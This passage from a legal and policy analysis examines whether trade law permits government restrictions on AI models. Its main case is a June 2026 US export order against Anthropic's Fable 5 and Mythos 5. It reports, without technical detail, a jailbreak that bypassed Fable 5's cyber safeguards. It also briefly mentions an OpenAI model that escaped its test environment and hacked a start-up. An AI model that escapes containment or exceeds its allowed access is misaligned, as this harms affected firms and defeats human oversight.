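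Even a ban that passes every test can lead to a claim for compensation. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body confirmed that a government can bring a non-violation complaint against a health measure that the exceptions would justify. Canada's complaint failed because Canada had reason to expect a ban on a product long known to cause cancer. A country whose chatbot Australia banned would have to show that it could not have anticipated the ban when it negotiated Australia's commitment. That might be possible for commitments made in the 1990s, but the country would also have to explain why it had expected at that time to sell chatbots in Australia.

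## The June 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Australian example assumes a government that wants to keep a foreign model out. In the first known order against particular frontier models, the United States instead barred an American company, Anthropic, from letting foreigners use its two newest models. The order was in force for 18 days in June 2026. No trade panel has considered it, so any view of how a panel would rule has to rest on the treaty texts and earlier rulings.

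### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

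A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of cyber capability. The order said that nothing in its section on the framework authorised a mandatory licence for new models. The Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement under other laws, early in the 60-day period.

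- **12 June.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
- **26 June.** A second letter let a list of trusted partners, along with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. The letter did not lift the licence requirement for Fable 5.
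- **30 June.** Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security problems proactively.

### What each side said

The 12 June letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. Officials gave reasons afterwards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when chief executive Dario Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*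 (2026). A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global.

Semafor reported another motive for the order, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised this in their talks about Fable and that the company blocks access from inside China.

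The government's best argument is based on the capability that the safeguard was meant to restrict. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who learned of a gap in the safeguard could reasonably worry that it might let through more than it had so far.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the gap was small. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that no tester had found one that opened up a wide range of cyber capabilities. The report behind the order came from Amazon researchers. Anthropic tested other models and found that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws. It argued that recalling a model over a gap this small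 would stop nearly all new releases if every developer faced the same standard.

Bracy reported in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order. They thought that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken tools away from defenders.

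The two sides agreed that a bypass existed but disagreed about how serious it was. The later evidence mostly supports Anthropic. The company says that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But this is Anthropic's account of the government's view, and the government has not published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned.

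Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted a statutory process that was transparent and based on technical facts, with rules that applied equally to all developers.

### The legal grounds in American law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Letters under such rules take effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters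 fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China.

Lawyers called this use of the rules new mainly because the department treated using a model as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer, but the weights stay on the provider's computers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export-control bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

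Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access to a model is as good as a transfer because a rival could use the model's replies to train its own. The essay finds this weak, since export rules let companies release a program's machine-readable code to foreigners in the United States even though an expert could work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He calls the legal framework "facially plausible" because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they were needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not say which answers were the problem.

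The order was also unusual because it applied worldwide, to a Canadian nurse as much as to a Russian officer, while the military-intelligence rule names particular countries.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the notice process that the 2018 Act requires. They also asked whether officials had tested every model against the same standard, and what would persuade them to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

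Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who warned that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

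### Did the order break a trade commitment?

Online access to a model is most naturally a service, and the services treaty does little for foreign customers, who were the people the order cut off. Another government would have had four possible claims:

- **Market access.** The order restricted an American firm, and this commitment protects foreign ones.
- **Equal treatment of trading partners.** The order treated all foreign countries alike, so no government could point to another that had done better. The exemptions of 26 June did not change this because, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), they went only to American organisations. Governments at the G7 summit that month discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, and a licence list that included some allies and left out others would have made this claim much stronger.
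- **National treatment.** A foreign security firm that sold services in the United States and relied on one of the models could say that the order put it behind American competitors. Until 26 June its competitors had lost the models too. For the next four days, some of them could use Mythos 5 and the foreign firm could not. The United States opened most computer services to foreign suppliers in the 1990s, so the claim might have succeeded for that period.
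- **Non-violation.** A government would have to show that the order upset a benefit it expected from American commitments. Those commitments concern selling to Americans, so it is hard to see what benefit a buyer of American services could have expected.

The result would differ if the models were goods, because the general ban on export restrictions would apply and a complainant would not have to prove discrimination or even lost sales. A complainant could quote the Commerce Department, which called access to the models an "export" in its letter. The United States would find this awkward to answer, but a panel classifies products itself and would probably look at what customers received. The letter also covered sending the weights abroad, which is closer to trade in goods, though Anthropic did not sell the weights of either model.

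Secrecy also helped the United States. The services treaty requires governments to publish measures "of general application", and a private letter to one company probably does not qualify. The public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

### Reactions abroad

The European Union had more reason than most to object, because Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and it lost that access within days. Politicians in France and Britain also responded, though not on behalf of their governments. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, said the order "should serve as a wake-up call" about depending on others for technology. The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

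No government appears to have taken the order to the WTO. A complainant must normally allow 60 days for consultations before asking for a panel, and the United States withdrew the order after 18 days. Panels can rule on measures that have ended, but they usually make no recommendations about them. Global Trade Alert's *Government lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the order's withdrawal as a change to an export-related measure aimed at a single firm.

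The weakness of the claims probably explains the absence of a lawsuit better than the timing does. Allied governments wanted the models back and Washington was deciding who would get them, so suing on doubtful claims would have been a poor way to regain access.

### Would the security exception have held?

If a foreign security firm's government had brought the national-treatment claim and established a breach, the United States would have invoked the security exception and told the panel to end its review there. A panel that followed the earlier rulings would have asked which of the circumstances listed in the exception applied.

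The clause on supplying armed forces looks promising because the letter's wording comes close to it. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes the letter's reference to "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," military-intelligence work. The services version of the clause would cover refusing access to a Russian intelligence unit, but it would cover refusing access to a hospital in Manchester only if the United States could show that it had no way to tell the two apart.

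For Fable 5, the United States had some evidence of this. Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably verify nationality, so it was unlikely to identify an intelligence officer using a false name. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen its small group of users. The United States could reply that in April unauthorised outsiders used information from a data breach to reach an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had also limited to selected partners. That incident supports tighter security at the partners, and perhaps a pause while they arranged it, but it is a poor reason to cut off every foreign partner and then readmit only American organisations.

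The emergency clause would be harder to satisfy. The United States could cite the war in Iran or Ukraine, both of which G7 leaders met to discuss the following week. The 2022 Hong Kong panel accepted that an emergency need not involve the countries in the dispute. The United States would still have to connect the order to the war. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from Russian or Iranian forces is a plausible link, but a ban covering every country weakens it.

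The way the order ended would count against the claim that there was an emergency of any kind. Relations between the United States and its rivals were much the same on 30 June as on 12 June, but Anthropic's safeguards and its promises to the government had changed. This suggests that officials were responding to a fault in a product.

The panel might also have considered good faith. Sacks said the order had nothing to do with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration, and the government lifted it soon after the company fixed the fault. But Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company, and that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. A panel could probably have accepted the government's good faith on this evidence, since at least some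 of the officials involved were sincerely concerned about safety. The defence would be more likely to fail on the listed circumstances.

### Would a public-policy exception have held?

Public order is the closest aim, since widespread cyberattacks on banks or power grids could threaten a fundamental interest of society. The United States would have had trouble showing that this was its aim, because its own letter did not mention cybersecurity. A panel that looked for the measure's purpose in its text would have found military intelligence. Officials' later statements would help, but the January 2026 tax credit ruling suggests that a panel may put little trust in an aim the measure does not mention.

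The next question would be how much the US order contributed to public order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide when to control a model. A government can consider whether the model adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools, or only whether it has a sensitive capability. He thinks critics underrate the second approach, because waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

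The necessity test is closer to the first approach, because it depends on what a measure achieves. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers who lost Fable 5 could have found the same flaws with several models that remained on sale. The government would answer that the order was meant to prevent a worse bypass, one that gave access to capabilities no other model had. This is a serious argument, but the government would have needed evidence that such a bypass was likely, which the Amazon report apparently did not provide.

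The improved safeguard is the obvious less restrictive alternative. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to a weaker model. The classifier also stops harmless coding requests more often. A complainant would argue that the United States should have demanded this fix and left the model running.

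The United States has a reasonable reply if, as Sacks says, it did ask and the company refused. A fix that did not yet exist was not available on 12 June, so a suspension until it was ready could pass the test, especially one that lasted less than three weeks. The government's defence would then depend heavily on what was said in the calls before the letter. The defence would be weaker for Mythos 5, because the reported bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

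The opening condition would probably have defeated the defence anyway. An American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one, yet the order left American users free to use both models. The shutdown applied to everyone only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale although, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same flaws. The government could point out that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. That shows some consistency between developers, but it does not explain why nationality was a good way to separate safe users from dangerous ones.

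### The same condition as a statute

Congress could have imposed the same safety condition on all developers, American and foreign. A statute could have barred them from offering a model in the United States or abroad if a published test showed that users could easily bypass its safeguards and get help with serious cyberattacks. A regulator could suspend a model the same evening, would have to give the developer its reasons within a few days, and would lift the suspension when a state laboratory confirmed the fix.

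Users would have noticed almost no difference in June. Fable 5 would still have gone offline on 12 June and returned on 1 July for both Americans and foreigners. Anthropic would not have needed to check anyone's nationality, and its foreign engineers could have kept working on the repair. Rozenshtein noted that a control on the model's weights might bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix it.

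The statute could also have kept access open to defenders by letting any operator of critical infrastructure, in any country, apply under published criteria, instead of using a list of American organisations.

The order restricted an American company's sales to foreigners, which services rules hardly touch. A statute covering all developers would be more exposed to trade claims because it would also keep some foreign models out of the United States. China could complain about a suspension of Kimi K2.7, for example. But the United States would have a much better defence, because the law would state its aim, apply the same test to American models and create a public record of the result.

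The main drawback of a statute for the government is that it would be bound by its own threshold. If the bypass in the Amazon report were enough to suspend Fable 5, the statute would probably also suspend GPT-5.5 and several older models that gave the same help without any bypass. A higher threshold would have left Fable 5 on sale. The June order let the administration avoid that choice, but a statute would force it to decide in advance how much help with cyberattacks it will tolerate from American companies.

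Passing a statute would also take longer than writing a letter, though a government with a statute already in place could act just as fast. Congress had not passed such a law by June and still has not. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

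## Legitimacy and the risk of abuse

A statute with a published threshold would have limited the administration's freedom in June, but it would also have made it harder to misuse a safety claim. Misuse can do harm in two ways. A government can engage in protectionism by calling a foreign product dangerous and restricting it to help local firms. It can also act without giving public reasons, which harms citizens even when officials are honest, because nobody outside the government can check whether they made a mistake.

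Protectionism and a lack of public justification do not always occur together. The June order hurt an American company, so it was hardly protectionist, but the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. President Trump openly gave his reasons for the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025, and they were mostly economic.

### Tariffs for a trade deficit

On 2 April 2025 Trump declared a national emergency over the US trade deficit and announced a tariff of 10 per cent on nearly all imported goods, with higher rates for many countries. In USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Statement on President Trump's Declaration* (2025), Jamieson Greer said the chronic deficit was evidence of a lack of reciprocity that "has weakened our economic and national security".

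Eight days later, the United States invoked the WTO security exception for these tariffs. *US brushes aside sharp concerns over its reciprocal tariffs at WTO* (Kanth, 2025) reports that China had put the tariffs on the meeting's agenda, but the American official chose to speak under "other business". The official argued that persistent deficits had eroded American manufacturing, weakened supply chains and left the country less prepared to defend itself. About 20 members expressed concern, and China replied that differences over trade could not justify a unilateral tariff war. *U.S. accepts China's request for WTO talks on 'reciprocal' duties* (Inside Trade, 2025) reports that the United States agreed to talks in a dispute China had already started, but still defended the tariffs as security measures.

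The national security defence of the tariffs would very probably fail before a panel. The 2022 panels did not accept that worldwide excess steel capacity was an emergency in international relations, and the United States has run a deficit in goods every year since the 1970s. The tariffs also covered Australia and Britain, which bought more American goods than they sold to the United States. But under the interpretation that the United States requested in March 2026, a panel could only note that Washington had invoked the security exception.

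The US Supreme Court stopped the tariffs before any WTO panel ruled. On 20 February 2026, it held by six votes to three that the 1977 emergency statute Trump had used does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). By then the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

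The Court decided whether the president had the power to impose the tariffs, not whether the deficit threatened security. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different statute on balance-of-payments problems. A domestic court can therefore rule against a president who exceeds his powers, but it is a poor check on false security claims.

### When the exception swallows the rules

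Before the December 2022 rulings, James Bacchus, a former chairman of the WTO's Appellate Body, warned in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the security exception could become a "black hole" in which exceptions turn into rules. He argues that for 75 years the restraint of the GATT's members did more to prevent this than its wording. They invoked the exception narrowly and avoided suing one another over it, so they never had to settle how far it reached. He supports review by panels but thinks rulings on security are a poor substitute for restraint.

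Restraint is fragile because it depends on what other governments do. If the United States can cancel a tariff promise by citing security, its partners have less reason to keep the promises they made in return. A government that needs the security exception for a truly dangerous AI model also suffers, because other governments have seen the exception invoked over a trade deficit.

The legal scholar J. Benton Heath raised a related problem in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2020. Governments now sincerely treat cyberattacks, disease and climate change as security threats, so an exception for rare crises could come to cover much of ordinary regulation. This seems the more serious worry for AI, because a country that uses AI in its cars, hospitals and banks could honestly describe a restriction on almost any of them as a security measure.

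A broad exception has defenders too. Pinchis-Paulsen (2022), in *Let's Agree to Disagree*, cites Heath's work to argue that the exception's vagueness lets it accommodate new concerns, and she thinks unilateral action can be a positive change in exceptional cases. Hrynkiv, in *Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law*, accepts that a narrow exception may miss cyber threats, but points out that vague standards make it harder to know what the rules require and easier to excuse breaking them. She proposes treating conventional and novel security measures differently. A government could restrict trade for a novel reason, such as a cyber threat, but it would have to pass checks on its good faith, and the countries it harmed could seek compensation or retaliate.

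### Asking when a state may act, but not how

Pinchis-Paulsen has also criticised the panels' method, in work with the economist Kamal Saggi and the trade law scholar Petros Mavroidis. They argue that panels look for an emergency to decide when a state may act, but neglect how it acts. A government with a real security concern can then choose a needlessly harmful response without anyone examining the choice.

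Suppose a country buys 100 million chips a year at a world price of $100. Its own factories make 50 million, and the army wants them to make 60 million, which they will do only if they earn $120 a chip.

- **A subsidy of $20 a chip.** Buyers still pay $100 and buy 100 million. Imports fall from 50 million to 40 million. The extra home-made chips cost about $100 million more to produce than they would have cost to import.
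- **A tariff of $20 a chip.** Buyers pay $120 and buy only 90 million. Imports fall to 30 million. The country bears the same extra production cost, and loses about another $100 million because buyers go without chips they would have wanted at $100.

A subsidy and a tariff both give the army its 60 million chips, but the tariff costs the country twice as much and takes twice as many sales from foreign producers. If the government mainly fears relying on imports and wants to cut them to 30 million, the tariff is the better choice. The subsidy would have to rise to $40 and would waste about $400 million, compared with $200 million for the tariff. The best instrument therefore depends on the government's exact aim, which the 2022 panels never made the United States specify.

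The three scholars want panels to identify the specific security interest and then ask whether the measure is rationally connected to it. This would be a fairly modest change, since the 2019 panel already required a plausible link, though critics could object that the words "which it considers" leave this judgment to the state. The change may be too modest to solve the problem. A tariff on chips increases local production, so it is rationally connected to that aim. Showing that it does needless harm requires comparing it with a subsidy, which is part of the necessity test.

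For AI, the question about means is often more revealing than the one about timing. A government that fears a foreign chatbot will leak official documents can keep it out of government offices. If it bans the chatbot for everyone, it should be able to explain what the wider ban adds.

### China's complaint about the EU's cybersecurity draft

The EU's draft revision of its Cybersecurity Act covers digital suppliers broadly enough that it could affect AI companies. On 4 June 2026 China criticised the draft in the WTO's Council for Trade in Services. According to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the draft would let the EU identify "countries of cybersecurity concern" on the basis of "non-technical risks". Regulators could then classify companies from those countries as "high-risk suppliers" and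 exclude them from the market. China called these criteria arbitrary and the law industrial protection disguised as cybersecurity, and said it would breach the WTO's services treaty.

The European Commission, which proposed the revision in January 2026, argues that a product's security depends partly on its supplier, because a foreign government may be able to interfere with that supplier. Laboratory tests for known flaws in a model cannot show whether the developer's government will later order a harmful update. The concern is reasonable because Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

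Outsiders cannot easily check a judgment about non-technical risk, and a government could use such a judgment to exclude any competitor. The EU's treatment of friendly countries would be one test of its sincerity. The June order showed Europeans that Washington can cut them off from a model overnight. If the EU's criteria ignored that kind of risk for American suppliers, China's charge of arbitrariness would be stronger.

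China could raise the matter early because the EU publishes its draft laws. The Parliament and the member states can still change the criteria before any company loses business. Foreign governments could not object to the June order in advance, because they learned of it when the models went offline. A security measure can therefore go through an open process, at least when it is a general law.

### Chinese models in American federal work

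In November 2026 Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

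The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the chairs' case in full, apart from a classified annex. They give several security reasons:

- **Hidden behaviour.** A model carries its developer's choices into every product built on it, and ordinary tests may miss the differences.
- **Dependence.** Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. Companies can rename and adapt a model, which makes it harder to trace than a radio mast.
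- **Cyberattacks.** An American developer found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Users can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

Some test evidence supports their concern. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, reports that in tests by the Commerce Department's AI centre, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

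China disputes much of this. In July it called on Washington to stop threatening its AI firms with sanctions (China Daily, 2026). In September its foreign ministry dismissed an American advisory that accused six Chinese firms of copying American models on an industrial scale, calling it "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026). Some American executives also see little to fear. Just Security quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that excellent open-source models "should be used".

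The chairs also have an industrial aim. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power and to direct agencies to use their products. In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, excerpted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that firms may choose Chinese models for their capability, low cost and flexibility.

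An industrial aim does not prove that the security reasons are false. If the danger is dependence on Chinese suppliers, supporting another supplier is a sensible response, and it hurts foreign firms less than a ban. The risk of cyberattacks is a much weaker reason for the proposal, because barring Chinese models from federal contracts would not stop a criminal from downloading one. Users can also strip the safeguards from the American open-weight models that the chairs want to promote. Hidden behaviour and dependence are better reasons to keep Chinese models out of government systems.

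For federal work, any of this would rarely be tested under trade law, because governments may generally favour local suppliers in their own purchases and China has not joined the WTO's procurement agreement. The bar in critical infrastructure is different because it would affect private banks and utilities. If the United States defended that bar on public order grounds, China could propose requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models instead, a milder measure that the Trump administration was already considering.

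### How a false public-policy aim comes out

Health, morals and consumer protection can also be pretexts, as the failed American attempt to defend its clean-energy bonus on moral grounds suggests. They differ from national security in how a false aim is exposed, as the 2000 ruling on South Korean beef sales illustrates.

South Korea required shops to sell either imported or domestic beef, not both, saying this stopped butchers from passing off cheap imported beef as expensive local beef. Such fraud did exist, but the Appellate Body looked at how South Korea dealt with similar fraud, such as selling meat from local dairy cattle as meat from prized native cattle. In those cases the government relied on inspections, record-keeping and fines. South Korea lost because it could not show why these methods would not work for imported beef.

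A panel could examine AI rules in the same way. If a country allowed foreign chatbots only on specially licensed platforms, to protect users from fraud, a panel would ask how the country protects users from fraud by local chatbots.

The security exception is a cruder check on abuse. Even a sincere measure fails if there is no emergency, but a protectionist measure may pass during one. For example, a government at war could ban the enemy's chatbot mainly to help a domestic developer, and a panel would probably accept that the ban might protect security.

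| Who might notice a false claim | Security framing | Public-policy framing |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | Often only after trade stops, unless the measure is a published law | Usually at the draft stage, when regulators publish it and invite comments |
| A WTO panel | Two years or more later; looks mainly for an emergency | Equally late; examines the aim and compares the treatment of local products |
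| Courts at home | Mostly ask whether the executive had the power | Can usually also ask whether the evidence supports the decision |
| Legislators and the public | Committees may see classified evidence; the public may not | Anyone can read the record |

WTO members are supposed to report trade restrictions and answer questions about them, but Pinchis-Paulsen argues that the secrecy of security policy gets in the way of both. The public-policy framing seems clearly better at exposing protectionism, though not quickly. China's complaint about the American tax credits took nearly two years to produce a ruling.

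### Who decides at home

Critics say that calling AI a security matter moves decisions from legislatures to executives. Scholars of security studies call this securitisation, in which officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group must handle it outside ordinary politics. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, applies the idea to the June order and the executive order that preceded it. It accepts that powerful models deserve some attention from security officials, but objects that a small group now decides who may use them, under criteria that outsiders cannot see. The executive order sets its threshold by classified tests, whereas the EU's AI Act publicly lists when the Commission may demand information from a developer or test its model.

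The article also warns that governments may gain too much influence over AI companies. Without a common standard, each company must negotiate with the government alone, and a company the government has already called a risk is in no position to refuse.

American law supports the critics on procedure. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual public-comment requirements and the usual grounds for suing an agency. That may be why Legion LegalTech, which challenged the June order, argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Under ordinary administrative law, a safety regulator would normally have to publish its reasons and defend them in court.

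Defenders reply that executives need to act quickly and keep secrets, and that legislatures deliberately gave them these powers. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that striking down the April tariffs would "effectively disarm the President" in international trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s sweeping ‘Liberation Day’ tariffs*. The argument is stronger for a leaked model than for a trade deficit, since officials must respond to the leak within hours.

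Security framing does not always sideline legislatures. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported, and the House chairs investigated for seven months before making their proposals. Courts also remain involved. In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt from the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance, a passage highlighted in Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (2026).

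Public-policy rules also give executives a great deal of power. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission order a model off the market. The security framing mainly changes the executive's duty to explain itself.

Governments can reduce this problem without publishing secrets. In some British cases, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates examine secret evidence on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. A similar lawyer acting for Anthropic could have tested the Commerce Department's evaluation of Fable 5 within days, although the public would still have had to trust the result.

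### Signs that a measure is about safety

Governments often have several motives at once, so no single piece of evidence would settle whether a restriction is really about safety. Some signs of sincerity are steps that also protect a ban in a legal dispute, such as publishing the threshold first and testing local and allied models too. Other signs are that the government accepts a cost to its own industry and that the restriction fits the danger. For example, if a model might leak data, a fitting restriction would keep it out of systems that hold sensitive data.

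Some evidence for a neutral rule already exists. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed standards, and most met none. If a government required this testing of every developer, its own companies would almost certainly have to do more testing too, so the rule would not target China alone.

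Publishing the evidence would help too. A June report by CNAS (2026) assessed seven leading Chinese developers and found that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. A regulator could use that finding to limit how often any model's agents may follow such instructions. If Chinese models then failed and American ones passed, the difference in treatment would be much easier to defend than a ban on Chinese models as such.

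Hidden behaviour that tests cannot find is the hardest case, because a government cannot publish a threshold for it. A rule based on the supplier's home country may then be the only practical one. The best evidence that the government is sincere is that it applies the rule only to systems where a hidden fault could do serious damage.

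## Effects on international cooperation

A government that judges AI models by their home country may protect itself well, but it has little to offer that country in return for cooperation. It may need that cooperation because a model trained in one country can do damage in another within minutes. Governments that want to reduce the danger together have to share information, accept one another's safety tests, and keep common limits on what anyone may build or sell. Trade law already has procedures for comparing draft rules and tests, and they work best when governments treat AI as an ordinary product. Limits on dangerous technology, however, have more often come from defence and foreign ministries.

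### How governments question each other's rules

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does most of its work before a rule takes effect. Suppose Japan plans to require a safety test for every household robot that runs on an AI model. If no international standard covers the test and the rule could significantly affect trade, Japan has to:

1. notify the other WTO members while it can still change the draft;
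2. send the text to any member that asks, and allow time for written comments (members recommend 60 days);
3. discuss the comments and take them into account;
4. publish the final rule and normally wait at least six months before applying it, so that foreign makers can adapt.

A government that is still unhappy can raise a "specific trade concern" in a committee of all the members, which meets three times a year. In a presentation, Locks (2023) described the committee's two main jobs as managing these tensions and exchanging information on subjects such as harmonisation. Governments were also notifying more and more digital rules. Companies can sign up for email alerts about new drafts, so a robot maker in Turin may hear of the Japanese plan as soon as the Italian government does.

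Members now send more than 4,000 notifications a year. From 1995 to the end of 2023, they raised roughly 800 specific trade concerns, compared with around 60 formal disputes that cited the agreement. Most disagreements over product rules therefore never reach a panel, although some end only because the complaining government gives up.

The committee hears more concerns about digital products than any other WTO body. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, nearly three years before the law entered into force, and no government appears to have brought a dispute over it. Governments classify notifications by product rather than technology, so any count of AI rules depends on whether to include rules such as cybersecurity requirements for cars that use machine learning. The committee also discusses AI in general terms. One of its eight thematic sessions in 2025 covered critical and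 emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors, according to Business and Maritime West Africa.

This system does not apply to export controls, or to rules about online access to a model if that access counts as a service. The services treaty requires a government to report new laws at least once a year, but only after adopting them and only if they significantly affect sectors it has opened.

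A government can use the system without revealing its secrets, because the agreement lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A state laboratory, for example, could publish its threshold and general method but withhold the prompts that produced dangerous answers.

### Accepting each other's tests

The same agreement requires governments to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. This duty is weak because the importing government decides whether the foreign procedures meet that standard.

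Countries can take about two decades to fully recognise each other's safety inspections. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the agreement did not take effect until 2017, after regulators had spent years auditing each other's inspectors. It did not cover every EU country for human medicines until 2019. Both sides had already been inspecting drug factories for decades, whereas the oldest state laboratories for advanced AI date from 2023.

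In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes. Its members have begun testing models together to see whether their results agree, but none has to accept another's results in place of its own tests.

For the most dangerous capabilities, recognition would also require considerable trust. Australia could hardly rely on a British test of whether a model helps with pathogens without seeing the questions and some of the answers, which both governments would least want leaked. Allies that already share intelligence could probably share this material, but Britain and China could not. Safety regulators who want to recognise each other's tests may therefore depend on arrangements that security officials built.

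### What AI clauses commit governments to

Governments could also cooperate on AI through their trade agreements. Li and Tanita found that the few clauses that mention AI by name mostly promise cooperation. Sisto and van der Marel's *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* defines AI provisions much more broadly, to include 22 types of clause that affect AI. These include promises not to tax electronic transmissions, rules on personal data, data flows and source code, and work on common standards. On this definition, 137 agreements contain 537 AI-related provisions, 60 per cent of which are binding.

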